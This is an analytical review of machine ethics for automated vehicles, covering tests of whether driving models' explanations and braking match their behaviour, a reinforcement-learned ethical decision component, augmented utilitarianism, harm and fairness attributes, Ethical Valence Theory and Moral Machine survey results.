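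Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unedited explanations matched the paths. When AutoVLA's explanation specified left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset. For Alpamayo-1.5, the figure was 71 of 155, slightly worse than chance. The comparison may understate how well Alpamayo-1.5's explanations match its paths, because they often describe small nudges around an obstacle, and a car that nudges left on a road bending right can still end up to the right of where it started. Even so, the explanation would be a poor guide for an investigator trying to work out where the car went.

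Results are worse for braking, which matters more for preventing harm. Cercola and colleagues placed a stationary obstacle in the car's lane in a simulator and compared each scene with an otherwise identical one without the obstacle. A probe detected the obstacle from Alpamayo-1.5's visual activity with a score of 0.998, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Yet 58.1 per cent of the planned paths ran into the space the obstacle occupied.

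A single plan might not matter if the model later corrected it, so Cercola and colleagues used a second simulator to let the model replan repeatedly as it approached a stopped vehicle. Adding the vehicle raised the rate of front collisions from about one run in four to about four in five, although gentle braking would have been enough to stop in time. In another test, a car ahead stopped at a position it had actually occupied during the recorded drive. In the 24 scenes where the model had to brake to avoid the car, it slowed by about 2 metres per second and still hit the car in 13.

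Removing the record of the car's own recent motion changed the planned distance and speed about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. This is probably because the network learned by imitation, and in ordinary driving a car's speed at one moment predicts its speed a moment later very well.

The written reason had even less influence on speed. Cercola and colleagues turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane, 8 metres ahead of the car. The share of explanations that called for a stop rose from 10.4 to 99 per cent, but the distance the car planned to travel changed by only 0.41 metres. The image changed too, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of the text. They also swapped explanations between scenes while keeping everything else the same, and this affected the planned speed less than changing any other input they tested. Manalu and colleagues found a larger effect, perhaps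 because they chose edits that reversed the decision and also measured sideways movement.

Alpamayo-1.5 was capable of braking properly. Its decoder builds a path in small steps, and Cercola and colleagues added a penalty at each step without changing any weights. In simplified form, the penalty is:

E = max(0, r − d)²

Here r is how far the planned path travels and d is the furthest point at which the car can safely stop. With the obstacle's exact position supplied, the share of paths running into it fell from 58.1 to 14.5 per cent, and collisions in the 24 braking scenes fell from 13 to none. The remaining failures in the first test were all at 8 metres, where there wasn't always room to stop.

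This result gives some support to the remedy Gros and colleagues propose, since a short written term corrected a learned planner. But d is a physical distance, so the penalty would be the same for a child and a concrete block. Supplying d is also difficult outside a laboratory. When Cercola and colleagues estimated it from the model's own visual activity, the method worked well at new sites in the same simulator but failed in the other simulator.

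Other VLAs have related weaknesses. Senna, which outputs decisions in words, chose to slow down or stop in 12 per cent of scenes whether or not there was an obstacle, even though it often mentioned the stopped vehicle. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, asked 13 models which things in a scene affected the car's behaviour and what would happen if they changed. The best model answered 70.6 per cent correctly, and four did worse than chance. Models that answered well were no better at adjusting their paths to the changes. The driving models also scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower than the general-purpose models they were built on. Training a language model to drive can evidently damage some of what it learned from text, and may also damage its moral concepts.

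Panda (2026), in *What Do They See?*, edited objects out of 210 scenes and found that vehicles and pedestrians in the car's way had the most influence on the path planned by the driving model Alpamayo 1. But deleting a pedestrian removes both a person who could be hurt and an object the car could hit, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. A better test would replace the pedestrian with a mannequin that moves in the same way and that the model can recognise as a mannequin.

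Cercola and colleagues simulated all the obstacles in their experiments, and the results may not apply to newer models. NVIDIA released the weights of Alpamayo 2 Super, which is more than three times the size of Alpamayo 1, in August 2026, according to its *LLM Info*. The language models inside the VLAs that researchers have tested may well be able to handle moral attributes, so the general claim that these networks can't is hard to defend. One can still make the narrower claim that a concept in the text, or even in the network's activity, may have little effect on what the car does.

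### The Ethical Decision Head

Developers could train a network on moral choices instead of hoping that moral attributes will emerge from driving data. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) built a component that would take over when braking can no longer prevent a collision. It chooses between keeping course, swerving left and swerving right. They trained a utilitarian version, meant to minimise casualties, and a Kantian version, meant to treat keeping course as a duty.

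The component doesn't receive camera images. Its input is a list of 40 numbers, including the car's speed, the number of passengers and the number of pedestrians in the way of each of the three actions. A small network with two hidden layers turns these into a probability for each action. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the network to increase a reward:

R = 0.3 · R_base + 0.7 · R_learned

R_base encodes fixed safety constraints. R_learned comes from a second network trained on human judgements. Two people from a college population, neither of whom had studied these ethical theories, looked at pairs of outcomes and picked the more ethical one. The second network learned scores that fit their choices:

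P(A preferred to B) = σ(R_learned(A) − R_learned(B))

As before, σ turns any number into a probability. The bigger the difference between two scores, the more confidently the network predicts which outcome a rater will pick.

Mbrice and colleagues used 160 written scenarios for training and 40 for testing. They marked the component's answers against a rulebook whose answers sometimes differed from the raters'. Under the Kantian rules, the right answer was always to keep course, so the network could succeed while ignoring its input. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that this test only checked that the training worked and gave no evidence of Kantian reasoning.

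The utilitarian version answered 42.5 per cent of the test scenarios correctly. It never swerved left, although that was the correct answer in half of the 200 scenarios, so always swerving left would probably have scored higher. Without the human judgements, accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent. The two figures may not be directly comparable, because 42.5 per cent is 17 out of 40, while no whole number of correct answers out of 40 gives 90.3 per cent.

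Mbrice and colleagues attribute the failure to the raters' preference for self-sacrifice or inaction over steering harm towards someone else, which the network learned. On their view, it learned ethics as people practise it. This may be partly right, but a preference for self-sacrifice does not explain why the network swerved right and never left, unless the scenarios happened to put the self-sacrificing option on the right. Their training curves suggest a more mundane explanation. The learned reward levelled off while the real results kept getting worse, which they describe as overfitting to noise in the human judgements. Two raters are too few to distinguish a common moral intuition from individual habits.

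The inputs already contain the moral attribute that matters most. Under the utilitarian rule, the right action is the one with the fewest pedestrians in its way, and the inputs include that count for all three actions. A one-line program could follow the rule without training by picking the smallest count. The experiment therefore resembles Guarini's small network more than a driving policy, because people chose the attributes and the network only had to learn how to use them. It provides no evidence about whether a network could find moral attributes in a street scene.

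Scoring the answers against a rule about numbers also limits what the experiment can show about people. Suppose a rater chose to spare one pedestrian waiting on the pavement over two who had run into the road, because the two had caused the danger. A network that learned this preference would be wrong under the rule.

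## Harm, responsibility and fairness as attributes of a traffic situation

Someone who would spare one person on the pavement rather than two who ran into the road cares about how the danger arose as well as how many people get hurt. Aliman and Kester designed augmented utilitarianism to take both into account, and Gros and colleagues want to use this ethical framework for vehicles.

### Scoring the whole event

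Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, start with the worry that powerful AI systems could pursue their goals too literally. In an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a system told to make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins. Defining the goal better may not help. Even if the goal is for everyone to flourish, according to the best psychological measure of well-being, the system could kill everyone, because nobody would then be left who wasn't flourishing.

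Aliman and Kester blame the habit of scoring only outcomes. Classical utilitarianism gives each resulting state of the world, s′, a score U(s′), regardless of how it came about. They replace this with:

Uₓ(s, a, s′)

In Uₓ(s, a, s′), s is the situation beforehand, a is the action, s′ is the result and x is the person judging. Suppose a cyclist breaks her wrist, in one case because a vehicle cut in front of her and in another because she rode into its side while looking at her phone. If s′ records only injuries, U(s′) is the same in both cases, but Uₓ(s, a, s′) can differ because it also depends on s and a.

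Aliman and Kester call x the experiencer, a member of society who imagines or watches the whole event and evaluates it. In a companion paper, Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, break this evaluation down further:

Uₓ(s, a, s′) = vₓ(mₓ((s, a, s′), Bₓ, Pₓ, Eₓ))

The event produces a mental state mₓ, which also depends on signals from the person's body (Bₓ), past experience (Pₓ) and surroundings (Eₓ). The function vₓ turns that state into a number. No car could compute this, and Aliman and Kester propose a simpler approximation for practical use. Under the full formula, the same person may judge the same event differently in ten years, which is why they want society to update its goal functions at regular intervals, much as it holds elections.

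In the version for vehicles, a legislature or other governing body would appoint the experiencers, but the studies so far have used volunteers. Gros and colleagues asked them what the vehicle should do rather than what they would do themselves, and compare this to John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose rules without knowing their own place in society. The comparison is a bit generous, since volunteers know their usual role in traffic, for example whether they cycle to work every day.

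Aliman and Kester contrast their framework, augmented utilitarianism, with three older ones. Virtue ethics focuses on the agent, deontology on the action and consequentialism on the outcome. Augmented utilitarianism considers all three, as well as the experiencer.

### Harm as something an agent does to a patient

The framework draws on dyadic morality, a psychological theory by Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray. As Aliman and Kester summarise it, people condemn an act more strongly the more they perceive an intentional agent damaging a vulnerable "patient", the one on the receiving end. Breaking a norm and provoking negative feelings also contribute. In one study, how quickly people described an act as immoral predicted how quickly they categorised it as harmful. This suggests the two judgements are closely linked, but not that perceived harm causes the moral judgement.

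The theory fits traffic imperfectly. A car with a broken brake wire has no intentions, so people may condemn it less than they would a reckless driver, even if the injuries are identical. They may also blame the company that programmed the car. A pedestrian who steps out without looking is a patient because she may be hurt, but also an agent because she helped create the danger.

Aliman and Kester describe augmented utilitarianism as non-normative. If a society wants to maximise some measure it has chosen, such as well-being, the framework is meant to identify what that society should want an agent to do. In her dissertation, *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles*, Gros (2026) instead calls the framework "meta-ethical".

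Neither label fits very well. Gros and colleagues also make harm minimisation a central principle, which is a moral commitment, as is deciding whose judgements count. The studies can be purely descriptive, because they record what people think, but the results serve as instructions once a vehicle acts on them.

### Five levels of attributes

Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, turned the framework into a list of attributes. They took the top level from dyadic morality and adapted most of the rest from biomedical ethics, in particular Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's textbook on the subject. This is the revised version, which includes two additions that participants suggested, environmental harm and energy efficiency:

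| Who or what (level 1) | Consideration (level 2) | Group (level 3) | Attribute (level 4) | Instances (level 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Utility | Harm | Physical harm | Severity; temporary or permanent |
| Patient | Utility | Harm | Psychological harm | Family status |
| Patient | Utility | Harm | Perceived vulnerability | Age; physical condition; gender |
| Patient | Utility | Harm | Environmental harm | Damage to nature, animals or property |
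| Patient | Utility | Social utility | Social status | Age; physical condition; profession; gender; family status |
| Patient | Fairness | Liability | Moral responsibility | – |
| Patient | Fairness | Fair opportunity | Fair innings | Age |
| Vehicle's action | Fairness | Liability | Legality | – |
| Vehicle's action | Fairness | Fair opportunity | Lottery | – |
| Agent (the car) | Cost | Timeliness | Time of arrival | – |
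| Agent (the car) | Cost | Financial cost | Self-preservation | – |
| Agent (the car) | Cost | Environmental cost | Energy efficiency | – |

Level 2 comes from the medical trade-off among how much a patient needs treatment, what the treatment costs and who has a fair claim to it. For a vehicle, need corresponds to the harm it might do, and cost corresponds to delay and repairs.

Gros and colleagues work at level 4 because they want attributes that explain a decision. Age appears in three places in the table, under perceived vulnerability, social status and fair innings. Explaining that a vehicle gives a child extra protection "because of her age" therefore doesn't provide a reason that anyone could assess. In their 2024 paper, they see the same weakness in the Moral Machine's results about children.

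The drawback of level 4 is that most of the categories a camera could plausibly detect, such as a wheelchair or an approximate age, are at level 5. Someone has to specify how to get from level 5 to level 4.

### Three kinds of harm to people

Gros and colleagues define *physical harm* as the amount of bodily damage to everyone concerned, from a bruise to death. They define *psychological harm* as any psychological damage to the victim or to others, such as the victim's family and friends. If a vehicle passes a cyclist so closely that its mirror brushes her sleeve, she may suffer no physical harm but enough psychological harm to give up cycling.

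Their studies, however, represent psychological harm mainly through family status, on the assumption that more people suffer when a parent dies than when someone without a family does. This is a crude proxy, because the death of a single man with forty close friends may cause more grief than that of a father whose children haven't spoken to him for years.

*Perceived vulnerability* is harder to isolate. Gros and colleagues define it as vulnerability "not directly linked to physical harm", and give the example of a disabled person who seems more vulnerable even when she would suffer the same injury as anyone else. But participants who considered it relevant mostly explained that a disabled person is less able to get out of the way. That makes a collision more likely, so it belongs in an estimate of physical harm. Isolating vulnerability in the defined sense requires comparing a wheelchair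 user with another pedestrian who is equally likely to be hit and would suffer the same injury. Some people would still want to protect the wheelchair user, perhaps because they think society owes more to those who already face disadvantages, while others would see no reason to treat the two differently.

### Causing danger, being liable and breaking the law

Under the definition that participants received, a person is *morally responsible* for creating, by their actions, a situation that puts themselves or others at risk. This is mostly a definition of causing danger. Moral liability requires more, since a person can cause danger without deserving to bear any extra risk for it. Breaking the law is different again, as some invented cases show:

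| Case | Caused the danger by acting? | Morally liable? | Broke the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cyclist rides through a red light without looking | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A three-year-old runs after a ball into a street where crossing is legal | Yes | No | No |
| A man filming himself steps backwards into the same street | Yes | Yes | No |
| A woman faints and falls into the road | No | No | No |
| A cyclist without a legally required bell waits at a light as a lorry loses its load | No | No | Yes |

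Gros and colleagues support their use of responsibility with a principle from the philosopher Antti Kauppinen. Under this principle, anyone who can shift a risk of harm from a non-liable party to a liable one must do so, and must not shift it the other way. Because the principle is about liability, it would not permit a vehicle to endanger the three-year-old to protect an adult who was standing still. A vehicle that applied the participants' definition of responsibility might endanger the child, because the child caused the danger by running.

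The meaning of *legality* has changed over the course of the project. In the methodology paper, it is whether the vehicle's own action complies with the rules of the road. Gros, Kester and colleagues define it in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* as whether the individual's behaviour violated traffic laws, though their table still lists it under the vehicle's action. The difference matters on the narrow road with the double yellow line, where legality counts against crossing the line to pass the cyclist under the earlier definition, but depends only on whether the cyclist has broken a traffic law under the later one.

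### Fair innings, lotteries and shared risk

According to the *fair innings* argument, everyone is entitled to live a certain number of years, and anyone who dies sooner suffers an injustice. It has at least two readings. Suppose the entitlement is 70 years. On a strict reading, an 8-year-old and a 40-year-old have equal claims, because neither has had 70 years. On another reading, what counts is how far a person falls short:

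shortfall = max(0, 70 − age)

The child is then 62 years short and the adult 30, so the child has the stronger claim. Both readings treat a 75-year-old and a 90-year-old alike. The definitions don't settle which reading is right, and the choice makes a big difference to how a vehicle would treat most pairs of pedestrians. According to the methodology paper, the argument can also imply in medicine that people who have had their innings are no longer entitled to care. Applied literally to traffic, that would leave a healthy 75-year-old with no claim to protection.

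A *lottery*, meaning a random choice, is an odd item in a list of attributes because it isn't a feature of the situation. It makes more sense as a procedure for when the attributes don't favour either option. Gros and colleagues doubt that vehicles would ever need one, since two options will almost never be exactly equal. But a lottery also makes sense when the estimates are too imprecise to show which option is better, for example when one scores 5.1 and the other 5.2, and the estimates could be wrong by a whole point. Choosing at random would at least prevent a tiny bias in the estimates from repeatedly putting the same kind of person at risk.

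The table has no attribute for the equal distribution of risk. Two ways of passing the cyclist could create the same total risk of injury, with one putting nearly all of it on her and the other splitting it evenly between her and the passenger. If physical harm is summed over everyone concerned, the two are equal. Many people would call the even split fairer, especially since the passenger gains from overtaking. The table also omits consent, even though the 2024 paper names autonomy as one of the four principles behind the list. The passenger chose to get into the vehicle, whereas the cyclist had no say in that choice.

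### The child and the adult

Gros and colleagues compare a vehicle that must risk injuring either a child or an adult to a doctor with enough medication for only one of them. Most people would protect the child. Suppose the injury would be equally bad for both, so that physical harm gives no reason to prefer either. The choice could still rest on vulnerability, fair innings or the family's distress, and these come apart once the details change:

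| People at risk | Vulnerability favours | Fair innings favours | Family's distress favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child of 8 with parents; healthy adult of 40 who lives alone | The child | The child | The child |
| Athletic boy of 15 with parents; wheelchair user of 40 who lives alone | The wheelchair user | The boy | The boy |
| Child of 8 in care with no close family; healthy mother of three, aged 40 | The child | The child | The mother |
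| Frail woman of 85 with a large family; healthy adult of 40 who lives alone | The woman | The adult | The woman |

The fair innings column uses the shortfall reading. A vehicle with a simple rule to protect minors would protect the younger person in the first three cases, but the rule would not settle the last. Someone who supported the rule because minors are vulnerable would disagree with its result for the wheelchair user, and someone who supported it out of sympathy for families would disagree with its result for the mother.

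The family column may also make some readers uncomfortable. It implies that a child in care deserves less protection because fewer people would mourn her. People can accept grief as a real harm and still refuse to let it decide who gets hit. They can't express that refusal if they are asked only about "a child", which is a good argument for level 4.

### The Agent-Deed-Consequences model

Veljko Dubljević and Eric Racine proposed a rival psychological account, the Agent-Deed-Consequences (ADC) model. According to the model, people judge an event by assessing the agent's character, the nature of the action and the results at the same time. *Morality on the road* (Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues, 2025) applies the model to low-stakes traffic. It describes a driver who is ten minutes late and approaches a light that has just turned yellow, with the main road apparently deserted. Under the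 model, the driver's impatience and entering on yellow might both count against her, while the empty road makes a bad result unlikely.

The inputs closely resemble the agent, action and outcome of augmented utilitarianism. Gros and colleagues object that the model often lacks the detail needed to tell which attributes belong under each heading, and their own table is much more detailed. But its entries under "agent" are the car's time of arrival, repair costs and energy use. None of these concerns character, so the part of the framework that should come from virtue ethics is missing.

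The two schemes could therefore assign responsibility differently. Suppose one cyclist swerves into a vehicle's path to pull a toddler out of the road, and another does it to impress his friends. Both caused danger by their actions, so they are equally responsible under the definition Gros and colleagues use. An ADC assessment would rank the rescuer well above the other cyclist. If responsibility is supposed to reduce someone's claim to protection, the ADC ranking seems much closer to what most people think. However, a vehicle would have trouble telling the two cyclists apart.

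### Ethical Valence Theory

Ethical Valence Theory is closer to something a vehicle could run. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) treats every road user as having a claim on the vehicle's behaviour, which is stronger if a collision would hurt that person more. Each person also has a valence, a weight that reflects what the public finds acceptable and can depend on categories such as age group or type of road user. When the vehicle can't satisfy everyone's claims, it decides between them using a rule called a "profile".

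If every available action leads to a collision, the vehicle estimates the harm to each road user k as:

hₖ = cₖ · ‖v_after − v_before‖

The part between the bars is how much the collision changes that person's velocity. The constant cₖ depends on the type of road user and the kind of collision, and reflects the probability of serious injury. The vehicle then weights each possible harm by its probability to get an expected harm. Suppose it has two options, with these invented values:

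| Option | Expected harm to cyclist | Expected harm to passenger | Total | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 8 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Swerve into barrier | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

A utilitarian profile minimises total harm, so the vehicle brakes in lane. A contractarian profile, based on Rawls, minimises the largest expected harm as long as everyone else's stays below a danger threshold. If 5 is below the threshold, the vehicle swerves. Valences can also change the result. If the cyclist's valence is 1.5 and the passenger's is 1, the weighted totals are 13 for braking and 12.5 for swerving, so the vehicle swerves under the utilitarian profile too. Evans and colleagues also propose an egalitarian profile that penalises unequal outcomes. Unlike the attribute table, these profiles make the distribution of harm explicit.

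The contractarian profile also requires the vehicle to keep obeying the traffic code and not to endanger people who had no part in the conflict, for instance by driving onto the pavement. Suppose a man has stepped into the road without looking, and the vehicle can either hit him and probably kill him, or mount the kerb and probably bruise a bystander's leg. Under the contractarian profile, the vehicle may not mount the kerb. A function that weighs harm against responsibility could allow it, because the difference in harm is so large. Bystanders have a strong moral claim not to be involved, but it seems wrong to treat that claim as absolute when the alternative is a death.

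For the boy of 15 and the wheelchair user, the result depends on how people are categorised. If the only relevant valence is a higher one for minors, the theory favours the boy, and nobody can tell whether vulnerability or fair innings justified the higher number. Evans and colleagues intend valences to reflect factors such as vulnerability, fairness and liability, not popularity, but a weight attached to an age group can't separate these factors, so the level 4 attributes are better in this respect.

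Evans and colleagues agree that a trained network doesn't engage in ethical deliberation, because it has no grasp of what its data mean, but they say the same of models built from hand-written descriptions. On this view, a vehicle with a variable called "harm" in its goal function isn't reasoning about harm either. The function restricts what the vehicle does, and the people who wrote it did the moral reasoning. Like Kant's distinction about acting from duty, this view gives no reason to prefer symbols to networks.

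### Whether medicine is a good model for traffic

An automated vehicle decides whom to endanger among people who would mostly be fine if it weren't there, whereas a doctor with too little medication decides whom to help among people who are already ill. Many people think that harming someone is worse than failing to help, so a principle acceptable for rationing medication may not be acceptable for choosing whom to hit. Also, a patient who accepts the risks of a treatment usually hopes to benefit from it, but a cyclist is exposed to risk so that someone else can arrive sooner.

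Some of the borrowed principles are controversial even in medicine. Gros and colleagues cite the argument that patients can forfeit a claim to care if smoking or refusing a vaccine caused their illness, and they model a pedestrian's responsibility on it. They acknowledge that social utility, fair innings and lotteries are disputed, and say they included these principles so that participants could judge them. They also note that the traditional principles proved insufficient during the COVID-19 pandemic, when Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues proposed a new set for allocating scarce resources, including priority for the worst off. Triage most resembles a crash when resources are scarce, so this weakens the case for using the older principles as a template.

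This matters because people asked to rate a list tend to think in its terms and can easily miss an omission such as consent. Those who rated this list did add environmental harm and energy efficiency, neither of which has a biomedical equivalent.

### Counting the same thing twice

Suppose a collision would do 10 units of damage to either of two pedestrians. One can jump aside and has a 20 per cent chance of being hit. The other uses a wheelchair and has a 40 per cent chance. Their expected physical harms are 2 and 4, so the wheelchair user's harm already carries twice the weight. If the vehicle then adds 2 points for vulnerability because she can't move away quickly, it counts the same fact twice.

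Gros and colleagues recognise that some level 5 features relate to several attributes. Family status, for example, affects both psychological harm and social status. They respond that they take both into account and that participants don't have to trade one off against the other. This response works when participants rate each attribute separately, but not once a goal function adds the attributes together.

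Aliman and Kester suggested clustering correlated parameters and giving each cluster a single weight. This partial solution would help avoid double counting in the case of the wheelchair user, but correlated parameters can also be separate reasons. People who break traffic laws often cause danger too, and someone might reasonably hold both against them. A better check is to remove one reason and see whether the other still applies. If someone thinks the wheelchair user would deserve extra protection even if she could move away as fast as anyone, they have a reason separate from physical harm. Otherwise, they are counting the same harm twice.

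### Attributes a vehicle cannot see

In one scenario from the methodology paper, an empty vehicle's brakes fail as two pedestrians, a cashier and a lawyer, cross in front of it. Participants are told that the two "look similar". The scenario can show whether people think profession should count, but an engineer could not use an answer of yes, because no camera could distinguish the cashier from the lawyer.

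The vehicle cannot detect family status either, which is a serious problem for estimating psychological harm. It could assign the same amount of grief to every death, but then psychological harm would mostly rise and fall with physical harm. Fair innings requires an estimate of age, and the law may limit how a vehicle can use that estimate. Responsibility is somewhat easier to assess because the vehicle may have tracked the pedestrian for several seconds and can check whether the light was red, though it can rarely determine why she stepped out.

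Gros and colleagues included psychological harm and fair innings among the six attributes in their experimental goal function but left out perceived vulnerability, even though it has some of the most visible signs, such as a wheelchair or a white cane. The other four attributes were physical harm, moral responsibility, legality and environmental harm.

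## Asking people which attributes should count

A list of attributes adapted from medical ethics is only a proposal until someone asks people about it. The Moral Machine is the largest attempt to find out how people want automated vehicles to choose, and Gros and colleagues designed their studies partly in response to its weaknesses.

### Whom people spare in the Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In each session, a visitor to the website saw 13 unavoidable crashes and clicked on the outcome they preferred for each. The software varied nine factors: whether the potential victims were humans or pets, how many there were, their age, gender, fitness and social status, whether they were crossing legally, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the vehicle had to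 swerve to spare them.

*The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences in the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists how much each factor changed the chance of being spared. The strongest preferences were for humans over pets (0.58), more lives over fewer (0.51) and the young over the elderly (0.49). An effect of 0.49 means that players spared the younger side about three times in four. Crossing legally and having a higher social status each had an effect of 0.35. The other effects were much smaller: 0.16 for being fit, 0.12 for being female, 0.10 for being a pedestrian and 0.06 for staying on course.

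These averages hide differences between countries. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Islamic countries, and players from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of people who crossed illegally. Awad and colleagues suggest this is because those players are used to seeing people break the rules. The sample was also self-selected, since it included only people who chose to visit the website. The results correlate with established measures of national culture, which is good evidence that people weren't clicking at random but doesn't show that the players were typical of their countries.

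The scenarios mixed attributes at random, which lets researchers separate the effect of age from that of fitness, because young characters appear alongside every combination of the other features. Gros and colleagues seem mistaken, then, in objecting that random mixing makes it hard to tell how each attribute influenced the players. Their better objection is that the results show whom people spare but not why, so the effect of 0.49 for age combines several possible reasons. Players also had no way to add a consideration that the researchers had overlooked.

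Another problem is that players had to sacrifice one side or the other. Paulo and colleagues describe two experiments in which the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray let people choose to treat both sides equally. In the first, with 2,352 people in the US and UK, 96.1 per cent preferred saving children to saving the elderly when those were the only answers. When equal treatment was also available, 77.3 per cent chose it and 22.2 per cent chose the children. The wording exaggerated the change, since equal treatment was the only answer that didn't mention killing. Bigman and Gray fixed this in a second experiment with 843 Americans, and 61.1 per cent still chose equal treatment over favouring either age group. But even when they could choose equal treatment, 81.6 per cent wanted to save the larger number of people.

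Awad and colleagues replied with data from a part of the website where players could correct the preferences that the software had inferred from their choices. Nearly all of the 585,531 people offered this option changed something, but the strong preferences, including the one for saving the young, stayed strong. As Paulo and colleagues point out, those players may not have wanted to contradict choices they had just made. It is also unclear what people meant by equal treatment, since some may have wanted the vehicle to ignore age and others to choose at random. The preference for saving more lives seems reliable, but the preference for saving the young depends heavily on how researchers ask the question.

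### Rating reasons instead of choosing victims

Gros and colleagues asked 100 volunteers how relevant each of ten attributes was to what a vehicle should do. They recruited the volunteers on a university campus and paid them 10 euros each. All were under 35.

The scenarios covered 11 topics, such as a child, a disability, a pedestrian's responsibility and damage to the car. Each topic had a critical version, in which harm was likely, and a non-critical version closer to ordinary driving. After each scenario, the volunteers rated all ten attributes from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"), explained their ratings and could add attributes of their own. These are the average ratings:

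| Attribute | Critical | Non-critical |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Perceived vulnerability | 3.55 | 3.27 |
| Moral responsibility | 3.11 | 2.89 |
| Fair innings | 3.08 | 2.59 |
| Legality | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Lottery | 2.39 | 2.03 |
| Car preservation | 2.01 | 3.80 |
| Arrival time | 1.99 | 2.37 |
| Social utility | 1.86 | 1.63 |

Gros and colleagues treat the differences between critical and non-critical scenarios as significant for four attributes: physical harm, psychological harm, legality and car preservation. They conclude that when lives are at stake, people put them ahead of the law and the car. They also suggest that fairness is more prominent in non-critical scenarios, but their figures don't support this. Responsibility, fair innings and the lottery all scored lower in those scenarios, and only legality scored higher.

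Social utility came last in both columns, whereas social status had a sizeable effect in the Moral Machine. Gros and colleagues suggest that students tend to be more progressive and that having only two options in the Moral Machine pushes people towards a "least worse" answer. Asking directly may also matter, because few people will write on a questionnaire that a lawyer is worth more than a cashier, though some might favour the lawyer when they have to pick one.

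The low score for social utility is more robust than it looks, because the attribute had several chances to score high. When several scenarios involved an attribute, the researchers kept the highest average, since they wanted to know whether the attribute was ever relevant. Moral responsibility had only one scenario, and the uneven number of scenarios makes the order of the attributes in the middle of the table less trustworthy.

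At the end, the researchers asked whether the ten attributes completely defined how a vehicle should decide, and the volunteers split 51 to 49. When asked what was missing, they most often named the surroundings, such as whether the vehicle is in a city or on an empty country road, and what a crash would damage there. The researchers used the volunteers' suggestions to add two attributes to the revised list, environmental harm and energy efficiency. Gros and colleagues count this as a success for the method, which is fair, but they didn't ask a new group whether the longer list was complete. Their next study used the original ten attributes, and participants proposed much the same additions again.

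### What a relevance score leaves out

People disagreed about how relevant fair innings is in critical scenarios, although its average rating of 3.08 could be mistaken for mild support. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings vary, was 1.53. It would have been only 1.41 if equal numbers of people had picked each of the five ratings. So the ratings must have been concentrated towards the two ends of the scale, with some people finding fair innings highly relevant and others rejecting it. A vehicle that gave it a moderate weight might satisfy neither group.

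The scores also don't measure trade-offs. In critical scenarios, physical harm scored 4.61 and car preservation 2.01, but this doesn't mean that people consider an injury 2.3 times as important as a damaged car. Some of them might accept any amount of damage to the car to prevent a broken leg. To find out how much of one thing people would give up for another, researchers have to make them choose, which Gros and colleagues did in a later experiment.

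Gros and colleagues infer from the ratings that an attribute's weight may have to change between critical and non-critical situations, and they suggest a separate function for critical ones. But people's ratings can change while their values stay the same. Suppose a volunteer thinks a broken leg is as bad as 10,000 dented bumpers. If the vehicle must either break someone's leg or dent its bumper, the bumper hardly matters, and she gives car preservation a 1. If nobody is likely to get hurt and one route would scrape the bumper against a post, the bumper is nearly all that is at stake, and she gives car preservation a 4. She weighs injury against damage the same way in both cases, and a function with fixed weights would reproduce both judgements because it multiplies each weight by the amount of harm or damage at stake.

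### Drawings and animations

Gros and colleagues then tested whether the way they presented the scenarios affected the ratings. One group of 103 people saw line drawings, and a second group of 101, studied about a year later, saw computer animations. Both groups also read a short description. In one non-critical scenario, an empty vehicle drives down a narrow one-way road with a pedestrian on each pavement, one of them in a wheelchair. The vehicle can slow down or keep closer to one side.

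The researchers expected the animations to engage people's emotions and make their answers more utilitarian, meaning more concerned with reducing total harm. They conclude that this is what happened. These are the averages for six of the ten attributes:

| Attribute | Critical, drawings | Critical, animations | Non-critical, drawings | Non-critical, animations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.54 | 4.63 | 3.58 | 3.77 |
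| Perceived vulnerability | 3.54 | 3.67 | 3.28 | 3.72 |
| Moral responsibility | 3.12 | 3.55 | 2.92 | 3.23 |
| Legality | 2.46 | 2.83 | 3.08 | 3.15 |
| Car preservation | 2.01 | 2.34 | 3.81 | 3.11 |
| Social status | 1.86 | 1.98 | 1.63 | 1.88 |

Some of the results fit their conclusion. In non-critical scenarios, physical harm and vulnerability scored higher with animation, and the score for car preservation fell from 3.81 to 3.11.

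But the largest rise in critical scenarios was for moral responsibility, from 3.12 to 3.55. Someone who only wants to minimise total harm has no reason to care who caused the danger, so if anything this rise makes the answers less utilitarian. A simpler explanation is that viewers can see a pedestrian walk into the road in an animation but have to imagine it from a drawing. Social status also rose significantly in both kinds of scenario. Gros and colleagues interpret this as concern for society as a whole and for sharing benefits and burdens equitably, but ranking people by their value to society is nearly the opposite of treating them equitably. Even car preservation rose in critical scenarios, although Gros and colleagues don't report that rise as significant.

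The drop in car preservation may also have little to do with moral values. When Gros and colleagues asked whether the non-critical scenarios were critical, 60 per cent of the answers were correct for the drawings, but only 50 per cent were for the animations. The animations apparently made harmless scenes look more dangerous. In the non-critical scenario about damage to the car, the score for physical harm rose from 2.66 to 3.38 as car preservation fell. People who think a pedestrian might get hurt will naturally worry less about damage to the car, even if they haven't become more utilitarian.

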